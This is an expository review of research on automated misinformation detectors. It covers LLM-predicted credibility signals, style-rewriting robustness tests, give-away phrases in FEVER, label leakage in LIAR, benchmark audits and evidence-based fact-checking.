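A different approach is to ask a language model about specific warning signs in each article. PASTEL, the method introduced in *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2025), uses a version of LLaMA 2 to answer a separate question about each of nineteen signals with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The signals include missing evidence, clickbait, emotional language, spelling mistakes and a lack of expert sources. Most of them come from a list that a group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, drew up to help people judge what they read.

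The next step combines the answers without using any verdicts. Write Λ*ᵢ* for the nineteen answers about article *i*, and *yᵢ* for its unknown label, misinformation or not. The model assigns a probability to every combination of answers and labels:

$$p_w(\Lambda, Y) = \frac{1}{Z_w}\exp\Big(\sum_i w^\top \phi_i(\Lambda_i, y_i)\Big)$$

Here *φᵢ* records features such as which questions got a definite answer and which answers agree, *w* holds the weights, and *Z_w* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training finds the weights that make the observed answers most likely, summing their probability over all possible labels. Signals that largely repeat one another shouldn't count twice, as they would in a simple vote.

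PASTEL therefore avoids labelling articles by their outlet's reputation, but *y* is only the two-way split that best explains which signals occur together. If clickbait, insults and emotional language tend to appear in the same articles, *y* may separate sensational from sober writing.

Leite and colleagues compared PASTEL with RoBERTa on four datasets, training on one and testing on the others. PASTEL's macro-F1 averaged 0.75 and RoBERTa's 0.46. These are the averages for each test set:

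| Test set | Fake articles | Real articles | PASTEL | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet | Checked | Checked | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet | Checked | Mostly or all from E! Online | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| FakeNewsAMT | Written by paid online workers | Political news | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Celebrity | Checked | Checked | 0.80 | 0.48 |

PASTEL's advantage is large, but RoBERTa is a weak baseline here, scoring close to chance. Three of the four training sets contained only a few hundred articles. When RoBERTa was trained on Celebrity and tested on GossipCop, which covers the same subject, it matched PASTEL at 0.69. Changing the training set hardly affects PASTEL because only the weights on LLaMA's answers change, not the answers themselves. None of these models was trained on a large collection of outlet labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether PASTEL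 would beat one that was.

PASTEL, which relies on warning signs of this kind, missed 33% of the misinformation on average and wrongly flagged 11% of the other articles when trained and tested on the same dataset. Sensationalism appeared in 69% of the misinformation it caught and 3% of what it missed, and emotional language appeared in 52% and 0%. Some contrast is inevitable because PASTEL bases its verdicts on these signs. But the figures also mean that about a third of the fake articles showed almost none of the nineteen signs, at least as LLaMA judged them. A model that had learned only the style of unreliable outlets would probably miss many of the same articles.

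### Test labels that depend on the outlet

The tests of outlet-trained models differ most in the source of their labels. The F1 scores below aren't strictly comparable because Helmstetter and Paulheim's is for fake tweets only and the others average both classes.

| Test set | Fake items | Real items | Result for the outlet-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | From flagged websites | From Reuters | F1 0.96 |
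| Helmstetter and Paulheim's tweets | Checked | From trusted accounts | F1 0.77, tweet only |
| Kaggle | Unclear | Unclear | F1 0.67 |
| FakeNewsNet | Checked | Mostly from E! Online | F1 0.60 |
| Snopes articles | Checked | Checked | Labels line up fairly well with verdicts |
| BuzzFeed articles | Checked | Checked | Little separation |

The best score comes from the set where both classes have outlet labels, and the worst from a set where someone checked every article. The models and topics also differ, so the table can't show that the source of the labels caused the whole difference. High scores on sets like ISOT show that reliable and unreliable outlets differ in similar ways across collections, which is useful for rating new outlets.

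Checking every article removes copied labels from the test, but the verdicts can still depend on the outlet. On BuzzFeed's posts, a program given only whether a page was partisan or mainstream would have an AUC of 0.78. An outlet-trained model could therefore score well on individually checked news by recognising partisan outlets.

To rule this out, researchers would have to compare false and true articles from the same outlet, and none of these studies did. They could use BuzzFeed's already checked posts to test whether an outlet-trained model ranks the misleading posts from each right-wing page above that page's other posts.

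## Experiments that change the style and keep the facts, or the reverse

Individual fact-checks don't fully separate style from truth, because most of the false articles come from outlets that also write differently. Researchers can separate the two by editing the articles themselves. Here is a short invented news item with two edits:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Millbrook council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in March. A surveyor's report put the cost of repairs at $1.2 million. |
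| New style, same facts | They've pulled the plug! In a gut-wrenching 5–2 vote on Tuesday, Millbrook council KILLED OFF the town's swimming pool, which shuts in March. The excuse? A surveyor's $1.2 million repair bill. |
| Same style, one altered fact | Millbrook council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in March. A surveyor's report put the cost of repairs at $4.2 million. |

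If a detector rates the first version reliable and the second unreliable, it is responding to style, because the vote, dates and sum are the same in both. If it gives the first and third versions the same score, it isn't using the repair cost. Both comparisons keep the topic and event fixed, which is hard to do by splitting a dataset.

A verdict that stays the same after an article is restyled is weaker evidence than one that changes, because a detector that relies on topic would also keep its verdict. A detector may fail on the third version only because the article alone doesn't give it enough information to judge.

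Edits can also show whether a model uses a feature that merely correlates with the label. For example, the word "never" is unusually common in contradictory sentence pairs, but a classifier trained to judge how two sentences relate may not rely on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) removed such features with small edits that kept the meaning, and found that BERT depended on nine of ten features and RoBERTa on six. Two models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same data.

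### The case for style

The best evidence that style is useful comes from Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*. They collected 1,627 articles linked in Facebook posts that BuzzFeed News had fact-checked, and measured features such as common words, parts of speech, readability and the share of quoted text. In each round, they tested their classifier on outlets that were not in its training data.

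The classifier distinguished strongly partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78 for the partisan class. It flagged 89% of the partisan articles and 38% of the mainstream ones as partisan. The stylistic cues also carried over from one political side to the other. A classifier trained without any left-wing articles recognised 74% of them as partisan, and one trained without right-wing articles recognised 66% of those.

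Potthast and colleagues then tried to separate false and misleading articles from true ones, using only the partisan outlets. The best F1 for the fake class was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 from calling every article fake. One style classifier that scored 0.46 flagged 49% of the fake articles and 41% of the true ones as fake. Its accuracy was 55%, compared with 61% for calling every article true. More training data might help, since they had only a few hundred articles, but the first task worked well with only about twice as many.

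They suggest using style as a first filter, since 97% of the 299 fake articles came from partisan outlets. At the rates above, the filter would flag about 63% of the collection. If it misses true and fake partisan articles equally often, it would catch about 88% of the fake articles. That is a modest gain over picking 63% of the articles at random, and fact-checkers would still have to read everything the filter flagged.

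*Style-News* (Wang, Chang and Peng, 2024) deliberately builds publisher style into its system. A generator writes news in the style of a named publisher, one classifier predicts the publisher, and another predicts whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The publisher classifier distinguished CNN articles from *Daily Mail* articles perfectly, and most rival models came close. On a separate collection of Voice of America articles and machine-written news, the human-or-machine classifier had an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for RoBERTa.

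These are strong results for identifying who wrote a text, but they do little to support using style to detect falsehood, because the "fake" class is machine-written news. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating all such text as false is a strong assumption.

### Articles restyled to look like the opposite kind of outlet

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, changed the style of the test articles and kept their labels. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. They tested 13 detectors on three datasets: the PolitiFact and GossipCop parts of FakeNewsNet, and LUN, the collection by Rashkin and colleagues in which every article has its source's label.

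All ten detectors trained for the task did worse on the restyled articles. Their F1 fell by 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact, 3 to 6 on GossipCop and 13 to 32 on LUN. The largest drop, 38 points, was for LLaMA 2, a general language model that had not been trained for the task.

The table gives the macro-F1 for RoBERTa and for SheepDog, a version of RoBERTa that Wu and colleagues trained to ignore style:

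| Dataset | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GossipCop | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LUN | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The drop is largest on LUN, as one would expect if models trained on outlet labels learn style. But LUN's unreliable class also mixes satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which have unusually distinctive styles, so the labels may not be the only reason. RoBERTa scored 0.52 on the restyled articles, about what guessing would give. If it had relied on style alone and the rewriting had worked perfectly, it would have got nearly every article wrong and scored close to 0, so it probably also used other features, such as topic.

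Two simpler detectors lost 13 and 17 points on LUN, while RoBERTa and two other recent language models lost 25 to 30. Stronger models also lost more on unseen outlets and topics.

SheepDog learns from rewritten training articles. For each one, GPT-3.5 writes a version in a sober tone and another in a sensational or emotional tone. Training then penalises the model when its predictions for the rewrites, *y*<sub>R</sub> and *y*<sub>F</sub>, differ from its prediction for the original, *y*:

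$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y_R, y) + \mathrm{KL}(y_F, y)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are the same. Training adds two other penalties to the KL penalty, the usual one for wrong labels and one for failing to predict which problems GPT-3.5 found in each fake article, such as a lack of credible sources.

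This method recovered a little under half of the loss on PolitiFact and all of it on the other two datasets. Almost all of the gain came from the rewrites. Without them, F1 on the restyled LUN articles fell from 0.86 back to 0.53, whereas without GPT-3.5's list of problems it fell only to 0.85. The method also improved results on the original LUN articles. Wu and colleagues say this is because LUN's test articles come from sites absent from the training data, although elsewhere they describe the split as random.

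Style-varied training is therefore a good defence against this kind of rewriting, but it doesn't teach a model to check facts. The style penalty is zero for any model that gives the same answer for all three versions, including one that judges by topic. On LUN, a higher F1 only means closer agreement with outlet labels. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test rewrites, so the defence might work less well against another writer.

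### Reversing the link between style and label

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a feature predicts one label in training and the opposite label afterwards. They used 16 datasets and seven detectors. Two detectors were language models prompted without further training, two were classifiers built on BERT and the similar model DeBERTa, and three used methods meant to reduce reliance on misleading features.

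The first experiment used the texts as they were. Software sorted them by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a language model finds the wording. In the training set most of the false items might be negative and most of the true ones positive, while the test set reversed this. A control model learned from a random sample of the same size. These are DeBERTa's accuracies on Pheme, a set of short rumour tweets, and on GossipCop:

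| Feature | Pheme, control | Pheme, link reversed | GossipCop, control | GossipCop, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90% | 31% | 48% | 57% |
| Style | 85% | 71% | 83% | 70% |
| Topic | 80% | 64% | 88% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 83% | 42% | 79% | 26% |

The perplexity drops are large on both datasets, but the other drops are hard to interpret because these test sets have only 21 to 64 items each. The style drops amount to six tweets and five articles. Wan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the best result.

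Some of the test sets may also contain mostly true or mostly false items. In one of the style tests, the control model got about 98% of 92 items right on a dataset where detectors otherwise do little better than guessing, which would be very unlikely if half the items were false. If so, a change in the share of false items between training and test could explain part of the drops.

The second experiment gives clearer results. An 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 rewrote every text in opposing styles, for example formal and informal, so the researchers could give any text either style and use the full datasets. They might train a detector on formal true items and informal false ones, then test it on informal true items and formal false ones. They also ran the experiment the other way round and averaged the results. The table shows average accuracy across the 16 datasets:

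| Detector | Ordinary training and test | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed | Sentiment reversed | Author's age reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% | 9% | 7% | 9% | 73% |
| DeBERTa | 80% | 7% | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| CATCH (meant to resist shortcuts) | 78% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 73% |
| Mistral, prompted | 54% | 54% | 54% | 52% | 55% |
| LLaMA 3, prompted | 59% | 56% | 57% | 53% | 54% |

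An accuracy of 7% is far below guessing, so the detector has to recognise the style almost perfectly and link it to the wrong label. In a follow-up test, detectors trained on the versions with altered sentiment also became better at classifying sentiment in unrelated texts, without being trained to.

The last column is a control. The language model was told to write as a young or an elderly person, but human judges could not tell the two versions apart. Accuracy fell only slightly, so machine rewriting alone doesn't explain the collapse in the other columns.

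In this deliberately extreme experiment, style predicts the label perfectly in training, so a detector that learned only style would fit the training data as well as one that learned only truth. The results clearly show that style is easier to learn. They don't show how heavily a detector relies on style when the link between style and label is weaker, as it is with hundreds of varied outlets.

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase, summarise or neutralise every text before training and testing. The best version raised BERT's accuracy from 9% to 59% when tone was reversed, from 7% to 63% for word choice and from 9% to 40% for sentiment. They report relative gains of up to 838%, but accuracy started so low that most results were still near or below chance. When there was no usable style cue to remove, as with the author's age, the rewriting lowered most detectors'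 accuracy by one to three points.

### Prompted language models

The accuracy of the two prompted models in *Truth over Tricks* barely changed when the link between style and label was reversed, partly because they had learned nothing from the altered training data. Their accuracy was also already low, at 54% and 59%, so it had little room to fall.

Averaging over both directions can also hide a strong preference for one style. Suppose a model calls every formal text true and every informal text false. It scores 100% when the true items are formal and the false ones informal, and 0% when the styles are swapped. Its average of 50% would look stable even though the model used only style.

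Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested prompted models only in the harder direction. They reused Wu and colleagues' rewrites, which make real articles read like a tabloid and fake ones like CNN or the *New York Times*. The models were LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their accuracy, averaged over four sets of rewrites, fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. LLaMA 3 correctly classified 87% of the original LUN articles but 49% of the restyled ones.

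On the most damaging set of rewrites, all three models scored below 50% on all three datasets, usually between 31% and 41%. Accuracy this far below 50% suggests that the new style pushed the models towards the wrong answer, since rewrites that only made the text harder to classify should have lowered accuracy towards 50%. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be less affected.

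The models remained confident as they became less accurate. Singh and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts *n* predictions into groups *B*<sub>m</sub> of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For LLaMA 3 on LUN, the error rose from 0.016 to about 0.34. On the restyled LUN articles, confidence stayed near 95% while accuracy was at or below chance. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

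The team also converted each model's internal state into a provisional answer after every layer. On original articles, the answer appeared about two thirds of the way through the network. Confidence then exceeded accuracy until the last layers reduced it. On restyled articles, this late correction mostly failed.

Sensational and emotional rewrites caused nearly all of the drop in performance. When GPT-3.5 rewrote true and false articles in the same alarmist tone, accuracy fell to between 58% and 83% of its original level, while sober rewrites left the models' calibration largely intact. Singh and colleagues suggest that an alarmist tone makes every article look fake. They acknowledge that sensational rewrites may instead be unusual text that would hurt the models on any task, and that testing the models on classifying the same rewrites by topic would help settle this.

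### Keeping the style and changing the facts

Researchers have run fewer tests that change only the facts. In one, Schuster and colleagues added or removed two negations, and their detector scored 53%. In another, they used a language model called Grover to write both the true and the false text by answering questions about CNN articles. People marked each answer as true or false and discarded the 29% that made no sense. The researchers then added the remaining answers to the articles and trained a detector to find the false ones.

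The detector was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common class. Some of its accuracy came from length, because the false answers tended to be longer. A classifier using only length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

In a separate test, the same kind of detector could tell with 95% accuracy whether a machine had written a single sentence at the end of a newspaper article. It was therefore sensitive enough to notice one sentence, but it was much worse at judging whether a sentence was true, with an F1 of 0.71. A volunteer given the same task scored about the same, 0.68, and a second volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. The size of the gap between the volunteers is uncertain because there was only one person in each condition.

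Wan and colleagues built two datasets in which true and false statements should differ only in a fact. They took questions with known answers, had a language model write a plausible wrong answer to each, and used fixed rules to turn each question and answer into a statement. For example, one true statement says that people were last on the moon in December 1972, and its false partner would give another date. The detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these datasets, and up to 40% worse than on a set of vaccine tweets.

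This result is less damaging than it looks. Each dataset has at most 1,000 statements, too few to teach a model facts such as when people last went to the moon, so the model must already contain them.

Neither study used outlet labels. Schuster and colleagues trained their detector on correctly labelled examples of the same kind of falsehood it was tested on, and it still performed poorly. A detector trained on outlet labels would be even less likely to learn to detect altered facts.

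### How well the rewrites keep the facts

All the restyling experiments assume that the rewritten article makes the same claims as the original. If it doesn't, a changed verdict may be correct.

Wu and colleagues checked this with GPT-3.5, the same model that had done the rewriting. It summarised the main claim of one version and judged whether the other version supported it. It found support in 86% to 89% of the pairs. The check covered only the main claim, and only rewrites in an objective tone. Sensational rewrites, which caused most of the drop in the prompted models' performance, seem more likely to add exaggerations.

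Even rewriting an article in a sober style can change what it claims. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 changed "a month ago" to "not long ago" and added "allegedly" to a statement the original presented as fact. Reputable newspapers hedge carefully as part of their style, but hedging a false claim also makes it less false.

Wan and colleagues asked three people whether each of 200 pairs of texts described the same fact. The judges were right 94%, 87% and 92.5% of the time. But half of the pairs were random mismatches, which are very easy to spot. If the judges got all of those right, they wrongly rejected about 18% of the genuine rewrites on average. Some rewriting methods also invented details, and one prompt, which asked for a news story based on a single sentence, added many.

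The edits meant to make articles false had a similar problem. Schuster and colleagues looked at the articles that people had misjudged and found that the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Some articles labelled fake may therefore still have been true, so the detector's 53% may slightly understate how well it did.

These errors are too few to explain the largest drops. If 18% of rewrites had changed the facts, and a perfect truth detector had disagreed with all of their labels, it would still have scored 82%. BERT and DeBERTa scored below 10% when tone was reversed. However, altered facts alone could explain the three-point loss on GossipCop.

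Style and facts are also hard to separate completely. The sensational version of the Millbrook story keeps every number but calls the repair bill an "excuse", which implies that the council had another reason for closing the pool. Under Park and colleagues' coding rules, a speculative claim like this could be enough for a mixed verdict. A detector that scores the sensational version slightly lower than the original therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake. For this reason, restyling tests should use human checkers to compare every claim in the two versions, including implied ones.

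## Audits of benchmarks that label each claim

Checking each claim removes the labelling error behind the *Daily Mail* example, but a model can still use shortcuts, predicting the correct label for the wrong reason. Since 2017, researchers have found such shortcuts in speakers' records, the wording of claims and search results.

### How LIAR and FEVER work

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. PolitiFact's editors had rated each statement on a six-point scale from "pants on fire" to "true" and explained each rating in a report. Wang read a random sample of the reports and mostly agreed with the ratings (kappa 0.82). The dataset also lists each speaker's job, party, home state and number of inaccurate statements.

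A system has to choose one of the six labels without any evidence. In one statement, Nancy Pelosi promised everybody lower rates under the new health care law. PolitiFact rated it false, partly because the study her staff cited suggested some people would pay more. A system can't learn this from the wording of the claim. Wang's best text-only model was right 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the same label.

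To build *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims instead of collecting existing ones. The annotators took a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each contained one fact. They then altered the claims, for example by negating them, swapping in a different person or place, or making them more general. This produced 185,445 claims. Annotators who didn't know which sentence a claim came from then labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". If they chose "supported" or "refuted", they also marked the sentences that justified the label.

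A system must find evidence sentences in Wikipedia as well as choose the label. A label of "supported" or "refuted" counts as correct only if the evidence is also right. For instance, to refute the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, the system could find the sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built was correct on 31.9% of claims, or 50.9% when only the label counted.

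### Give-away phrases in FEVER

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. Guessing would be right a third of the time, but the model was right 61.7% of the time. To find out why, they ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is how often phrase *w* and label *l* occur together, and the logarithm measures how much more common the label is when the phrase is present. The top phrases for "refuted" were nearly all negative. In the training set, 20% of all claims are refuted, compared with 83% of those containing "did not", 88% of those containing "failed to" and 90% of those containing "yet to".

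These phrases come from the way people turn a true sentence into a false one. In trials, most of Thorne and colleagues' annotators had trouble negating a claim without adding "not". The team changed the annotation software to highlight and discourage such claims, but the pattern persisted.

BERT might also have learned some of the answers from Wikipedia, which was in its training data. Schuster and colleagues checked this with a simpler model, which scored 57.3% with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones. Stored knowledge therefore seems to explain little of the result.

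They then built a test set in which the wording of the claim is useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that states a contrary fact, and then crossed the two:

| Claim | Evidence describes Tim Roth as | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | English | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | American | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an English actor | American | Refuted |
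| Tim Roth is an American actor | English | Refuted |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim, or only the evidence, scores exactly 50%. Given both, three models scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims, but between 56% and 59% on this set. Some of the drop may come from the models' stored knowledge, because half of the new material contradicts the real world (for example, it says that Roth is English). But a model that relied on the evidence provided would still have labeled these claims correctly.

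The drop is surprising because evidence seems to help a lot on the ordinary test. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. Much of that gain involves the third label, "not enough info". On supported and refuted claims, the only two kinds in the balanced test set, RoBERTa already scored 79.1% from the claim's wording alone, and evidence raised this only to 92.2%.

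Schuster and colleagues also tried to correct the training data by giving extra weight to claims in which a give-away phrase appears with an unusual label, such as a supported claim containing "did not". This raised BERT's score from 58.3% to 61.6% on the balanced set but lowered it from 86.2% to 84.6% on the ordinary one. The best of several later methods listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66.3% on the balanced set.

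### Speakers' records in LIAR

A speaker's record of inaccurate statements resembles an outlet's rating, because the same record is attached to everything that person says. In Wang's own experiments, adding this record lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 24.1%. Adding all the background data together raised accuracy from 27.0% to 27.4%, a gain of about five statements out of 1,283.

*Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reported the large gain. Its model was a different kind of neural network that used the speaker's profile both as extra input and to determine which words in the statement to emphasise.

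| Input | Accuracy on LIAR |
|---|---|
| Statement | 25.5% |
| Statement, party, location and job title | 27.9% |
| Statement and history | 38.5% |
| Statement and all four | 41.5% |

Oshikawa, Qian and Wang (2018), in *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection*, report that another team reached 45.7% by replacing LIAR's counts with a larger record of speakers' credibility. That team's model gave more weight to the speaker's record than to the statement.

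A speaker's record can be real evidence, since some politicians say more false things than others. But part of the gain may come from an error in the data, because LIAR's counts include the statement the model is classifying. If PolitiFact has rated a speaker only once and the record shows one "false" statement, the correct label must be "false". If the record is empty, the label must be "true", because LIAR doesn't count true statements. The dataset averages fewer than four statements for each of its 3,341 speakers, so this could affect many of them. Wang warned researchers to subtract the current statement from the counts first, but Long and colleagues don't mention doing so.

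Speakers' PolitiFact records are also unrepresentative. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) points out that PolitiFact may check a speaker's controversial false statements and ignore many uncontroversial true ones, so a mostly accurate politician can have a bad record. For such reasons, the paper leaves out speaker data.

Claim-level labels limit how much a detector can gain from recognising the source. The same speaker's statements can have different labels, so recognising the speaker isn't enough to determine the label. With outlet-level labels, all of an outlet's articles share one label, so a detector that recognises a familiar outlet can predict the label from that alone.

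### Search results without the claim

Giving a model evidence doesn't ensure that it compares the evidence with the claim. Hansen, Hansen and Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested this on 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes. The evidence for each claim was the text of the top ten Google results for it, without results from the site that had checked it. They trained models on the claim, the evidence or both. These are the macro-F1 scores:

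| Model and claims | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, PolitiFact | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Random forest, PolitiFact | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| BERT, Snopes | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Random forest, Snopes | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On PolitiFact's claims, BERT did clearly better with the evidence alone than with the claim and evidence together. The other differences between these two conditions are tiny, and all three models were most accurate on Snopes when given both. The Snopes results are weak evidence, though, because about 64% of those claims are false, and always answering "false" would have been more accurate than any of the models.

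Hansen and colleagues conclude that the search results contain a signal that depends on whether the claim is true. They don't identify it, but one likely candidate is other fact-checkers' debunkings, which may appear among the results. The kind of site may also differ between true and false claims. Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched about a false or misleading article were more likely to see an unreliable outlet than those who searched about a true one. And because Google matches results to the query, the "evidence only" model's input probably included much of the claim.

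Such a model would fail whenever opposite claims lead to the same pages. Hansen and colleagues give the example of "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". A later paper with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), also concludes that models respond to features typical of evidence about fake news rather than to whether the evidence supports the claim.

### An audit of 45 datasets

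Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025) report the largest audit so far in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. They collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 36 made up of claims and nine made up of longer passages, although not every test could be run on every dataset.

The keyword test trains a random forest to predict the label from only the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, after removing very common ones such as "the". A dataset fails if the random forest does far better than random guessing. The date test works the same way but uses only the date the item appeared. For tweets without a date, it uses the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which depend on the time of posting.

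| Test | Claim sets that fail | Passage sets that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 40 keywords | CoAID, IFND, MM-COVID, TruthSeeker2023, Twitter15, Twitter16 | BanFakeNews, BenjaminPoliticalNews, Celebrity, CT-FAN, ISOT, TI-CNN |
| Date | MediaEval, Rumors, Twitter15, Twitter16 | BanFakeNews, ISOT, TI-CNN |

In TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labelled false, except those that mention Trump, whose labels vary. Tweets containing the word "vaccines" are always labelled false, and those containing "marijuana" are always labelled true. If researchers collect true and false items at different times, a model can also predict the label from the news events an item mentions.

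A dataset can pass the keyword test and still contain phrases that give away the label. FEVER passes, although its give-away phrases are well documented. This is probably because the test first removes very common words, and lists of these usually include "not", the most useful clue. The test also checks only single words, so it misses "yet to", which is informative only as a phrase.

The third test, feasibility, is whether anyone could judge the claim. For example, no one can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Eight people labelled 1,230 claims from 29 datasets as feasible to judge from the text alone, feasible with a web search, or not feasible. A language model labelled 8,700. All nine annotators, including the model, found that at least half of the claims were impossible to judge without a search. In most of the datasets, fewer than 75% of the claims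 were feasible to judge even with a search.

Unanswerable claims give an advantage to models that use shortcuts. Suppose half the claims in a balanced true-or-false dataset are too vague to judge. A system that gets every clear claim right and guesses on the rest scores 75%. One that has only learned which words and dates go with each label might score 80% on clear and vague claims alike, and would look like the better fact-checker. Similarly, on Twitter15 and Twitter16, the date alone gives an F1 above 80%, while GPT-4, which Thibault and colleagues didn't train on either set, reached at most 67%.

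FEVER passes the feasibility test, but LIAR fails it. FEVER's annotators wrote claims that make sense on their own, whereas LIAR uses politicians' remarks, which often depend on context. FEVER's claims are therefore clearer, but having annotators write them also introduced the phrases that give away their labels.

Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without web search on 24 of the claim sets. Search improved its F1 on 14 of them and lowered it on 10. On FEVER, GPT-4 scored 89.2% without search and 88.6% with it. A language model trained on Wikipedia doesn't need to look up most of FEVER's claims, and its training data may also have included FEVER itself.

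The labels can also be too crude for scoring a system that explains its answers. One statement in LIAR-New, a newer set of PolitiFact claims, is labelled false because it accompanied a fake video, though the statement alone would be true. Two experts read GPT-4's reasoning for 100 LIAR-New answers that didn't match the label, and agreed that it was valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors are therefore due to the benchmark.

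### A review of 248 papers

Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection and repeated three of the studies. They found that very few of the methods verify facts. All of the article-level methods they examined rely on proxies such as sentiment, genre or topic. About 60% of the papers on claims also rely on proxies, such as style, the source's reputation or other users' comments. Fewer than 5% of the methods were tested in real time.

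Xiao and Mayer's first replication tested a detector trained on outlet labels, which none of the other altered-fact experiments did. Nasir and colleagues had trained a neural network on ISOT, which labels articles by outlet, and it was right 99.5% of the time. Xiao and Mayer collected 100 new articles each from Reuters and the *New York Times*. In half of each set, they changed names, negated verbs or altered figures while keeping the outlet's style.

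| Test set | Unedited articles | After editing half |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 72.7% | 50.7% |
| *New York Times* | 67.3% | 49.2% |

A detector that ignores the edits has an expected score of 50% on the half-edited sets, however often it labels either newspaper's articles true. The results are close to 50%, although with 100 articles per set a small sensitivity to facts could go unnoticed. The paper's error rates are harder to interpret because they imply that the model labeled every unedited Reuters article in the mixed set false, which conflicts with its 72.7% accuracy on the originals.

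The second replication tested a system for finding troll accounts on Reddit. The system used six measures of how much an account's activity overlapped with that of known trolls. Only one, comments on posts that trolls had also commented on, consistently gave an accuracy above 60%. The system could find accounts that behave like the trolls already on its list, but not new kinds of troll.

The third audit examined a 2018 system that predicts Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings from a site's articles, Wikipedia page, social media accounts, web address and traffic. On 11 of 12 test sets, the articles and Wikipedia page alone predicted the ratings about as well as all the inputs together. Xiao and Mayer call the system effectively a text classifier. A Wikipedia page can describe an outlet's reputation directly, so part of that text may be other people's judgement of the outlet.

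### Fact-checking with evidence from the web

Xiao and Mayer say little about large language models, which have made it much easier to check claims against retrieved pages. The main benchmark for this is *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), which contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. *AVeriTeC* labels each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

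Its design addresses several of the older problems. Annotators rewrote each claim so that it made sense without the original article. They then broke the fact-check into questions and answered them using a search tool limited to web pages published before the claim. Another annotator, who saw only the claim, questions and answers, then gave a verdict. If it differed from the first verdict, new annotators tried again, and the team dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed. This step guards against verdicts that rest on assumptions about the speaker, a fault of some earlier datasets.

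*ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. The first row follows from the share of refuted claims:

| System | Language model | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | None | No | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o | No | 53.2% |
| ClaimCheck | o4-mini | Yes | 67.0% |
| InFact | GPT-4o | Yes | 72.4% |
| HerO | Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 75.2% |

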